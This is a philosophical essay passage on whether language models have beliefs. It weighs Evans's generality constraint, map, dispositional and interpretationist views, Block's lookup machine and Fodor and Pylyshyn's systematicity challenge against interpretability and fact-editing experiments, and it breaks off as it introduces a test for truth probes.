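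Fred Dretske held that representations are states with the function of indicating something. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. Dretske denied that these bacteria have beliefs, because he thought beliefs require an integrated collection of such systems, acquired partly by learning. He regarded how rich the collection must be as largely a matter of terminology. Integration does put some pressure on an organism to reuse its representations, though. An organism with only alpha and beta could be in beta without being in alpha, as though it believed "P and Q" without believing P. It would have to learn separately that the two states go together, and likewise for every other pair of related states.

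### Maps

Some philosophers deny that beliefs must be structured like sentences. David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson have proposed that beliefs are more like maps, and Camp has written about how thinking with maps would work.

Suppose someone's beliefs about the positions of 20 cities form a single map with 20 markers. The map shows which of any two cities is farther north, so it fixes the answers to 380 questions of the form "Is a north of b?" (20 × 19). If the person learns that Lyon is farther south than they thought, they move one marker, and this can change as many as 38 of the answers at once. If they had a list of 380 sentences instead, correcting one would leave the other 379 unchanged until they worked out the consequences. People don't seem to make dozens of inferences whenever they learn where something is, which favours maps over lists. A map of the solar system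 also shows, without any extra entries, that the number of planets is less than 9, less than 10, and so on.

The map theory of belief has other problems. People have inconsistent beliefs, but a single map can't put Lyon both north and south of Geneva, so the theory has to allow for several maps and explain how they are related. People can also believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain without having any view about their number or shape, and it is hard to draw a map that is equally noncommittal. Finally, someone who believes that Paris is north of Marseille can suppose the opposite, which would require a second map kept separate from the one they believe. The difference between believing and supposing would then lie in how the thinker uses each map, not in anything drawn on it.

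Map-like beliefs are still systematic. Anyone who can draw the river north of the mountain can move the symbols and draw the mountain north of the river. The marker for Paris is a reusable part, as Evans would want, but there is no marker for "north of", because the arrangement of the markers represents that relation. So the parts that recombine don't have to resemble words. The possible combinations are limited to what the map can show. The map can't represent Paris as old until the mapmaker adds a colour for old cities, which can then be used on any marker.

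This matters for language models because some of their internal states look more like maps than sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a linear probe to read the approximate coordinates of places from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 language models. The models had the same kind of representation for cities and landmarks. If a model uses such coordinates to produce its answers, it has reusable representations of places, even if nothing inside it resembles a sentence about them.

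### Dispositions and interpretation

Other philosophers think that internal structure is irrelevant to whether something has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Although nobody knows what is going on in his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

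On dispositional views, Rudolfo believes this because of how he is disposed to act and react. Early versions considered only outward behaviour and ran into an objection from Roderick Chisholm. Someone who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off rain, so we cannot describe the behaviour that goes with one belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel and other "liberal" dispositionalists accept this and allow the description to mention other mental states. They also include private reactions, such as feeling surprised or silently drawing a conclusion.

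If this is right, nobody could believe that Marseille is old without having other thoughts about Marseille or about age. A person with that belief should be surprised to hear that the first house there was built in 1950. If they also believe that Marseille is on the sea, they should be ready to conclude that at least one city on the sea is old. These dispositions involve several other propositions about Marseille and about being old, but it doesn't matter how the person acquired them. Ben could count as a believer if he had enough further dispositions to connect his original 400, even if he acquired each of the further ones separately too.

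Daniel Dennett's interpretationism is similar in this respect. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from the laws of physics, from how it is designed to work, and from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, which he called the intentional stance. When Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, we can see the pattern by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that fit such patterns and would be hard to predict in the other two ways. He therefore accepted that a good enough chess program would have beliefs.

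Dennett could explain, without appealing to recombination, why the creature with the hawk detector has no beliefs. Its behaviour is easy to predict from how the detector works, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. We would probably attribute many beliefs about hawks to a more flexible animal, combining concepts in many ways. But those concepts are ours, and Dennett's view doesn't require the animal to have internal states with matching parts.

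Davidson's requirement for belief was stricter. He thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, because an interpreter has to work out a creature's beliefs and the meanings of its words together. His argument about a dog that barks up a tree after a squirrel is close to Evans's concerns. We want to say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree, but the dog may not know that trees have roots or need water. Davidson held that a belief with definite content has to belong to a rich network of other beliefs, and that the dog has too few. His critics answer that the dog knows things about trees that we ignore, such as how they smell, and that many people believe boron is a chemical element while knowing almost nothing else about it.

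Davidson's view also leads to a strong kind of systematicity by way of language. He required an interpreter's theory to derive the meanings of all a speaker's sentences from a limited number of words and rules, like the 20-axiom theory that Evans discussed. An interpreter could not do this for a speaker whose sentences had no parts in common. Here too the structure belongs to the theory that describes the speaker, and Davidson made no claim about matching structure in the speaker's brain.

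Goldstein and Levinstein think that, on these views, the most serious threat to belief in language models is instability rather than a lack of recombination. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to attribute a stable set of beliefs and goals to it. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. They also point to agents that plan, write and debug software over many steps, whose behaviour is naturally described in terms of beliefs about the code, and conclude that the question is open. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are much more confident that language models have beliefs. According to Millière and Buckner's (2026) summary in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, they argue that we are justified in saying that these systems answer questions, and that answering a question makes sense only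 for something with beliefs and intentions.

### Networks without separate beliefs

In "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave another reason, besides the argument about concepts, for doubting that neural networks have beliefs. They started from the ordinary assumption that beliefs are distinct states that can act separately. Suppose Alice believes she can send e-mail from her office, and also that her research assistant is there. She wants to send e-mail and to talk to the assistant. If she goes to the office, we assume there is a fact about whether she went because of her belief and desire about e-mail, her belief and desire about the assistant, or both.

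Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. It had 16 input units, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, as well as four units in a middle layer and one output unit. After training, the network's information about all the sentences was spread over the same connections, and none of the connections stored the fact about dogs and fur alone. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and the strengths of the connections differed throughout. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which of the stored propositions produced a given answer. If human minds work like this, then humans have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. (They didn't claim that human minds do work like this.)

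The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon were looking at the wrong level. Similar sentences produce similar patterns of activity in a network's middle layer, and these patterns form groups that could act as distinct states even if the connections do not divide neatly. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this sort of answer, and objected that patterns of activity disappear within moments while beliefs can last for years.

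That objection has a good response. Philosophers commonly distinguish a standing belief from its occurrence in the mind. Someone who thinks plaid ties are hideous still believes it while asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this distinction to language models, with lasting representations in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passing ones in the activations. Researchers can also change one active representation in a large network and observe the effect. In Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, researchers altered the activations that represented the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it answered some questions by combining facts that it stored separately. In cases like these, it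 makes sense to ask which state was responsible for an answer, even though the network is distributed.

The debate over separate beliefs is distinct from the debate over recombination, because a system could have either feature without the other. Ben's 400 dispositions are separate but share no parts. On a map, the marker for Paris contributes to many beliefs, but the map has no separate state for each of them, such as the belief that Paris is north of Lyon or the belief that Paris is north of Marseille. So even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right that networks lack separate beliefs, it wouldn't follow that networks lack recombinable concepts.

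### Four standards for language models

Philosophers writing about language models have tended to ask what an internal state must do to count as a belief, and have paid less attention to the state's parts. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy.** The beliefs we read off from the representation should mostly be true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy explains why beliefs would be useful to the model. It is a weak test alone, because researchers can use only settled facts, and other properties, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners, will coincide with truth on almost any list of such facts.

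**Coherence** means that the beliefs should be roughly consistent with one another. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change how strongly the model believes it. The representation must also be "rich", meaning it works for logical combinations of sentences.

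**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading off beliefs should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this partly as a practical requirement, since a representation that differed for every topic would be of little use for finding out what the model believes.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation to produce its output. In one illustration, a model chooses an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple to take out into the rain. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now picks the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

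Richness is a different requirement from Evans's generality constraint. Richness is about applying words like "and", "or" and "not" to whole sentences, so a representation that works for "Paris is old" and "Lyon is large" must also work for "Paris is old and Lyon is large". Evans's constraint is about exchanging the parts inside sentences, so a thinker who can entertain the thoughts that Paris is old and that Lyon is large must also be able to entertain "Paris is large" and "Lyon is old".

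The difference is clear in the logic. Let b(p) be 1 if the model believes the sentence p and 0 if it disbelieves it. For full beliefs, coherence across logical combinations comes down to rules such as

$$b(\text{not } p) = 1 - b(p), \qquad b(p \text{ and } q) = b(p) \times b(q).$$

These rules treat p and q as units with no internal structure. Any assignment of 1s and 0s to the 400 sentences about cities obeys the rules, which then fix the value of every combination of those sentences. Ben could therefore memorise 400 answers, learn to use "and", "or" and "not", and be as rich and coherent as Ada without any reusable concept of Paris.

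Herrmann and Levinstein come closer to testing structure within sentences when they require the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", whose equivalence doesn't follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A system might pass by memorising that pair. But 20 objects give 380 such pairs, and a system that got them all right without having seen most of them would probably have reusable representations of the objects and of left and right. The requirement doesn't oblige researchers to test this. Uniformity doesn't establish reusable representations either, since the same truth direction could apply to cities and to numbers even if each sentence were an unbroken unit. A test of use could look for them by checking whether changing one belief about umbrellas had sensible effects on new questions about umbrellas, but the use requirement as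 stated doesn't demand this.

It would be unfair to call this a mistake, because Herrmann and Levinstein wanted conditions under which it is fruitful to treat a representation as a belief, and they fitted those conditions to what researchers can now measure. They also remark that it might be better to study how a model represents possibilities than how it reacts to sentences, which would be closer to Stalnaker's view than to Evans's. But a representation could do well on all four of their standards and still belong to a system without recombinable concepts, so anyone who accepts the argument at the start of this section needs a fifth standard.

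Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions go further in one respect. They argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect the models' behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a process of selection. The condition about structure resembles the map view. In one experiment, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, saw examples linking names for shades of red to numerical colour codes, and could then work out the codes for shades of blue. That would be hard to do without some representation of how colours are related. Goldstein and Levinstein mention but leave open whether the representations in language models have the fully compositional structure that Fodor had in mind.

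### Attitudes that need not be beliefs

One way to avoid these disputes is to stop asking whether the states are beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to describe AI systems in terms of "generalized propositional attitudes". According to Millière and Buckner, these attitudes leave out whatever is specific to belief and desire in humans, so researchers can make progress without first settling whether machines have minds. One of Chalmers's goals is "thought logging", or keeping a running record of an AI system's attitudes. He also says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. An interpretationist would just call this a belief, but the separate term allows people who disagree about belief to agree about the behaviour.

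A quasi-belief in this sense needs no recombinable concepts, or at least no more than the behaviour needs. But the question about generality remains when we change the word. If a log recorded that a model had a generalized attitude towards the proposition that Paris is old, a reader would expect the model to use that information in other thoughts about Paris and in comparisons with other old cities. If the state were only a response to one familiar string of words, the entry would be misleading, whether or not we called it a belief.

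Ried and colleagues took the opposite approach and compared a machine directly with Evans's constraint. Their machine is a simulated learning agent, far simpler than a language model. It encounters 27 objects, one for each combination of three masses, three sizes and three electric charges. The agent cannot observe these properties and can tell the objects apart only by number. It predicts the results of six experiments, two for each property. For example, an object's mass determines both how far it stretches a spring and how it moves after a blow. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, and the agent receives a reward for a correct prediction.

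An agent could memorise the right answer for each of the 162 pairs of object and experiment (27 × 6), as Ben would. The researchers built some agents that work this way, with direct connections from objects to predictions. In others, every path from an object to a prediction goes through one of nine nodes in a middle layer. Training strengthens successful paths. After training, the nodes mostly fell into three groups of three, with a group for each hidden property and a node for each of its values. One node might represent high mass, for example, with strong connections from all the heavy objects and to the results they produce.

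The agents with a middle layer did as well on familiar cases as the memorising agents, but learned much more slowly, training for 5 million rounds rather than 10,000. The researchers also withheld feedback on one pair of an object and an experiment, then tested the agents on it. The memorising agents guessed, and were right a third of the time. The agents with a middle layer were right 69 per cent of the time on average, although results varied a lot between agents. If such an agent has learned from the blow that object 5 belongs with the heavy objects, it can predict how far object 5 will stretch the spring without having tried it.

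Ried and colleagues conclude that their agent partly satisfies Evans's constraint. Each of its concepts applies to several objects, which is similar to what Carruthers requires of bees. This conclusion seems fair, with two reservations. First, they gave the agent exactly as many nodes as there were values to represent, which made it easier for the agent to find the right concepts, though they report that extra nodes only slow the learning a little. Second, Evans would also have wanted the agent to be able to consider a proposition without accepting it, and it can't. It can treat object 5 as heavy, and it can be wrong about that, but it can't suppose for the sake of argument that object 5 is light.

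### Which views make recombination a condition?

The views of belief differ on how many recombined thoughts a believer must be able to have, and on whether the believer must reach them using the same parts or abilities.

| View of belief | Recombined thoughts a believer must be able to have | Must the same parts or abilities be at work? |
|---|---|---|
| **Structured contents** (Evans, Peacocke) | All meaningful ones, at least as an ideal | Yes |
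| **Maps** (Lewis, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson) | All that the map can show | Yes |
| **Language and interpretation** (Davidson) | Most of those the speaker's language can express | No |
| **Dispositions and patterns** (Schwitzgebel, Dennett) | Some | No |
| **Sets of possible worlds** (Stalnaker) | None because of the content, but some because of how beliefs guide action | No |
| **Indicator states** (Dretske) | None in particular, though integration favours some | No |

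The argument at the start of this section succeeds only on the first view in the table, or one very like it. The other philosophers in the table reasonably reject either the claim that believers must grasp propositions or the claim that grasping them takes reusable parts. So the strong version of the constraint is a condition on having beliefs with structured contents, not on belief in general. Someone can hold that human beliefs have structured contents without holding that all beliefs do.

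The weak version has much wider support, because a belief has to work together with other beliefs. Even Stalnaker's account supports it, though his propositions have no parts. On that account, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. A state that affected only a model's answer to "Is Paris old?" would hardly fit this description. To guide action along with other beliefs, the state would need to bear on some other questions about Paris and some other questions about age. Without this requirement, it would be hard to explain why the hawk detector, or a thermostat, does not have beliefs.

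So if a language model failed the weak version, that would be strong evidence against belief on nearly every view. Passing it would not settle the disagreement about causes. If a model answered every new question about cities correctly, but used a vast number of unrelated dispositions like Ben's, a dispositionalist could say that it believed its answers, and Evans would deny it.

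## Is systematic behavior enough, or must the internal states be systematic too?

In principle, a system could answer every new question about cities using unrelated dispositions. The philosopher Ned Block explained how to build such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used it to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it.

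### Block's machine

Block argued against a view that goes back to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the version Block considered, anything that can respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent.

The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines that a large, clever and well-funded team lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and stores the list in a machine. When a user types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine responds sensibly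 to everything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

Block's machine would respond sensibly to questions about any city and any predicate in Evans's grid, though Block was not writing about the generality constraint. Nothing in the machine represents Paris or being old. It would even pass the test that separated Ada from Ben, who had to memorise 20 new sentences when he learned a new city. A user could type "Zorvik is a new town with 900 inhabitants" and then ask whether Zorvik is larger than Paris. The programmers would have prepared for that conversation too, because it takes less than an hour. So in principle, no behavioural test of a fixed length can prove that a system reaches new thoughts by reusing its concepts.

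Block argues that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would belong to it and not to its makers, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. But when his machine prints a clever pun, one of its programmers must already have thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation. Block also denies that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word we normally apply based on what something can do. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Once we learn this, we no longer take Jones's games as evidence of genius, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead us.

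Block doesn't require intelligent beings to work the way humans do. He imagines Martians who write journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument shows only that at least one way of producing intelligent-seeming behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, reveals that it isn't intelligent. This is partly right, because a machine that stores an hour's worth of conversations has nothing to print after the hour is over. But Block notes that programmers could prepare a machine for a test of any given length by storing a longer list of conversations.

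Nobody could build such a machine in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, that would leave 10²² possible opening remarks. Millière and Buckner explain why language models do not work this way. The models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. By late 2026, language models were proving open mathematical conjectures, whose proofs nobody could have stored in advance. There is no longer any serious doubt that they are productive in a broad sense.

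More careful sceptics hold that language models interpolate, meaning that they do well on questions that resemble many of their training examples and fail on questions that do not. Such a model would be more than a lookup table but might still lack general concepts. It might have something like Ben's phrasebook, except that each entry also covers similar sentences.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

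In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that systematicity poses a problem for connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. They observed that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor later wrote that a mind with only one of these abilities is conceivable, but no such minds appear to exist. He and Pylyshyn expected the same of most animals. An animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, for example, should also be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

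They explained this by supposing that people think in an inner code of symbols, the "language of thought". The thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John consist of the same symbols in a different order, so a mind with the symbols and the rules for combining them can produce both. A neural network has no such symbols. It holds information in the strengths of its connections, and it might learn to represent that John loves Mary without learning to represent that Mary loves John. If a network were systematic, this would be a lucky result of its training, because nothing in its design requires it.

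McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain the systematicity of thought, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought in a network, it is not an alternative to the language of thought.

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists refused the challenge because they thought the alleged regularities were spurious, while others, such as Paul Smolensky, tried to build systematic networks that were not classical symbol systems. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so the dispute could not be about whether to have them. By 1994 quite a few models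 were supposed to meet the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they did. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but defends their conclusion against the supposed counterexamples.

One reason for the stalemate is that the standard kept rising. In 1990 Fodor and McLaughlin held that a good explanation of systematicity must show that it holds as a matter of law, so showing that a network could become systematic wasn't enough. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, notes that symbol systems probably can't meet this requirement either. A programmer could easily write a symbol-processing program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

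Queloz also objects to the step from systematic thinking to a language of thought. People who can think one thing can also think another, but this is a fact about the activity of thinking. The claim that the contents of thoughts have parts is separate, and the claim that the brain manipulates symbols corresponding to those parts is a further one. Evans accepted that thoughts have parts but refused to commit himself to inner symbols. Queloz suggests that the explanation may be the reverse: our thoughts may have a regular structure because we acquire and use conceptual abilities in regular ways.

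The dilemma matters less for machine belief than for theories of the human mind. If a language model turned out to implement a language of thought, that would be a problem for connectionists who want a rival theory, but the model would have the kind of recombinable concepts that defenders of the generality constraint are looking for. The architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, but Evans's constraint applies to one thinker at a time, so if training has given a particular model recombinable concepts, it doesn't matter that other networks lack them. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a good reason not to assume that any given network has them.

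### One cause or several

Martin Davies, who invented the hawk detector, described in 1990 what to look for inside a network. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies Davies's account to language models.

Davies distinguished three ways a system might be said to know a rule. A system knows a rule explicitly if it stores the rule and consults it, as a program might look up the capital of France in a database. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its outputs are the ones the rule would give. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform both to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits the network's behaviour better, but not what goes on inside it. Between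 these extremes, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it does not consult a stored rule but the rule correctly describes an internal structure that produces its behaviour.

The main requirement for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity. When several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a system is causally systematic relative to that pattern if it has, in Davies's words, "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". Two such networks could give the same answers to the same four prompts through different internal states. In one, both prompts about the Eiffel Tower lead to a single state, which produces "Paris", and both prompts about the Brandenburg Gate lead to another, which produces "Berlin". The other has a separate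 state for each prompt.

To tell them apart, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a pattern, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, on which the first two prompts both depend.
2. Find an internal state that one of these prompts uses on the way to its answer.
3. Change that state so that it produces "Rome".
4. Check which of the other answers change.

| Prompt | Original answer in both networks | One state per landmark, after the change | One state per prompt, after the change |
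|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to … | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Brandenburg Gate, I need to go to … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The two networks differ only in the second row, which shows that the first has a common cause that the second lacks. Evans looked for evidence of such causes in how people gain and lose the ability to understand sentences, whereas researchers can look for them in a network by changing its internal states directly.

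Davies's condition is relative to a pattern, so a system can meet it for one pattern and fail it for another. In Budding's example, the pattern is a single fact in several wordings. A network could have one state for each of the 400 facts about cities and reach that state however the question is phrased. It would be causally systematic relative to each fact, but its state for "Paris is old" would have nothing in common with its state for "Paris is large". It would be like Ben, except that it could also handle paraphrases. To be organized like Ada, a network would have to be causally systematic relative to concepts, with one state that contributes to all 20 statements about Paris and another that contributes to all 20 statements about being old. To test for this, an experiment would change the state for Paris and look for effects on all the statements about Paris, including those about its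 size and age.

Davies added two more requirements for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for sentences. Inputs of the same kind must also share some property that makes them engage the same mechanism, and Davies thought networks with distributed representations could not satisfy this. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns share no identical property for a mechanism to respond to.

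Budding replies that inputs don't have to share an identical property if similar inputs have similar representations. Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, which can lead the model to process them in similar ways. Some relaxation of this kind seems necessary, because otherwise Davies would have to class every distributed network with lookup tables. But similarity comes in degrees, and Budding admits that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow the same route through a model. Repeated words allow a more direct answer. Millière and Buckner explain that a token's embedding is generic at first, so the two occurrences of "coffee" start out the same, although later layers may treat them differently.

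### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence that real models are causally systematic comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They studied GPT-J, an early language model, in two stages.

Meng and colleagues first tried to locate the facts. They took a prompt that the model completed correctly, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most important ones were in the small neural networks that transform the activations at each position, especially in the middle layers. They suggested that these networks work like a store of keys and values. The name "Space Needle" acts as a key, and the network returns a value that represents the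 Space Needle's properties, such as its location.

In the second stage, they edited the store. They calculated a new value, such as one linking the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and changed the model's weights so that it replaced the old one. After each edit they measured generalization, which is how often the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded, and specificity, which is how often the answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Both were high but not perfect. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

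Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge, which seems fair for single facts. If the model had a separate route for each wording, changing its answer to one prompt would not usually change its answers to the others. But both measures concern one fact at a time, so they can't distinguish Ada from the version of Ben that understands paraphrases. The suggestion about keys and values is more promising for concepts. Such a store resembles Block's machine, but its entries are for things rather than whole conversations, and a single entry for the Space Needle could contribute to many statements about it. The answer about the Brandenburg Gate is also encouraging, because the model combined the edited fact with something else it had learned about Berlin. Still, a model that had become more likely to write about Berlin whenever the Eiffel Tower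 came up might have produced the same answer. Other experiments are needed to find out how widely a learned fact carries over.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact in the place that was edited. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the parts that Meng's method had picked out. The fact may be spread over several layers, or several layers may do the same job. The same parts of a network can also take part in many different computations, which might explain why some edits disturb unrelated answers. Budding mentions these problems and concludes that we need a better idea of what common causes look like in language models. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge involves concepts or beliefs in any richer sense.

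### Testing new combinations

Interventions are difficult, so most researchers have tested whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts. A large language model's training text may contain trillions of words, so it is hard to know whether a combination is new to the model. Researchers have therefore trained models on artificial datasets from which they leave out certain combinations.

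Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of test. **Lexical generalization** means using known words in familiar structures. For example, if "hedgehog" appears in the training data only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw Emma", the test is whether the model can interpret "Emma saw the hedgehog". **Structural generalization** means understanding structures that did not occur in training. For example, if phrases like "on the table" describe only objects in the training data, as in "Emma saw the cup on the table", the model might have to interpret "The cup on the table fell", where the phrase describes the subject. Other tests use longer chains of phrases than those in training, such as "the cup on the table in the house in the park".

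In the early 2020s, standard transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) scored nearly perfectly on lexical tests and failed almost completely on structural ones. The lexical tests are closer to Evans's grid, because they put a familiar concept where other familiar concepts have already appeared. The structural failures at first posed a more serious problem for productivity, the capacity to form ever more complex thoughts. But in 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts argued that many of these failures came from superficial features of the datasets, such as a correlation between a structure and its position in the sentence. When they removed such features from the training data without changing its meaning, standard transformers did much better.

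The best-known attempt to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks rather than on one large dataset. Each task had its own randomly generated miniature language, whose rules the network had to work out from a few examples. If you learned that "dax" means jump, "wif" means clap, and "dax fep" means jump three times, you would probably guess that "wif fep" means clap three times. Because the languages keep changing, memorising what "dax" means does not help the network, and it has to learn how to combine whatever meanings the current examples provide. On new tasks, the network was as accurate as humans and reproduced some typical human errors.

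Critics have found that this success is fragile. According to Millière and Buckner, the objections of Goodale and Mascarenhas (in 2023) and of Woydt and colleagues (in 2025) include the following points:

- The network fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned.
- Its performance depends on arbitrary features of the input, such as which label goes with which meaning.
- It cannot go beyond the limits of its training, for example by repeating an action more times than it did in any training task.

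The problem with labels is the most worrying for anyone interested in concepts. Swapping the meanings of "dax" and "wif" leaves the rules unchanged, so it should not affect a system that combines separate meanings. The difficulty with extra repetitions may just be a limit on performance, like a person's difficulty with very long sentences. The critics conclude that the network has learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends on whether the network should be compared with an ideal symbol system, which never makes such errors, or with actual people, who sometimes do.

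Even without these objections, Lake and Baroni would have shown only what a transformer can learn from special training. The models of late 2026 were trained very differently and can do far more, so the old failures are a poor guide to their abilities. It is still unclear how regular those abilities are or what produces them. A model can perform well in one area because it has general concepts and in another because it has seen similar examples, and its overall success may hide the difference.

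There is some evidence that training can replace memorised answers with a more general solution. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. With enough further training, its performance on new examples can improve suddenly, sometimes becoming almost perfect. Measures of the network's internal complexity rise while it is memorising and fall just as it starts to generalise. This is what we would expect if the network replaced 400 separate dispositions, like Ben's, with 40 abilities, like Ada's. Tang and colleagues (2025) traced how a transformer solved an artificial test of new combinations, and found that different attention mechanisms performed different functions, such as keeping track of positions and retrieving the items to combine.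 Researchers have also found circuits in language models that bind properties to objects.

These findings show that transformers can develop structure that behavioural tests alone would not reveal, but not that a language model uses such structure for every subject. Beckmann and Queloz themselves argue that language models' understanding is radically different from ours because of "parallel mechanisms". If a model has several mechanisms for the same task, some may use reusable concepts while others rely on memorised answers. There may then be no single answer to whether the model is causally systematic, and researchers would have to ask about particular concepts in particular kinds of statement.

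### Systematic thoughts and a systematic body of thought

The word "systematic" also has an older and more demanding sense. Queloz calls the kind that Evans and Fodor discussed "microsystematicity", because it concerns the parts inside each thought. "Macrosystematicity" concerns how well a whole collection of thoughts fits together. Queloz breaks it down into five features, each of which a collection can have to a greater or lesser degree:

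- **Consistency:** the thoughts do not contradict one another.
- **Coherence:** they support one another.
- **Comprehensiveness:** they leave no important gaps.
- **Principledness:** general principles cover the particular cases.
- **Parsimony:** there are no more principles than necessary.

Eighteenth-century philosophers such as Kant had this richer ideal in mind when they called for systematic thought. Queloz thinks meeting it is now the more important challenge for AI, because the remaining defects of language models are most obvious when a model's explanation conflicts with the facts or with its other answers. He thinks that how much systematicity we should demand depends on why we want it in a given case.

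A thinker can have either kind of systematicity without much of the other. Ben's memorised answers can be perfectly consistent, while Ada could combine her concepts freely but hold careless and contradictory opinions. If a model sometimes states that Marseille is older than Lyon and sometimes that Lyon is older, its opinions are badly integrated, but it may still have recombinable concepts.

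## What would show that a truth representation is built from concepts?

A linear probe can classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Japan" as false, and then classify statements about other cities correctly, whether or not the language model has reusable concepts. At least three processes inside the model could produce that result. The three hypotheses and the test below are a reconstruction, though several parts of the test come from published experiments.

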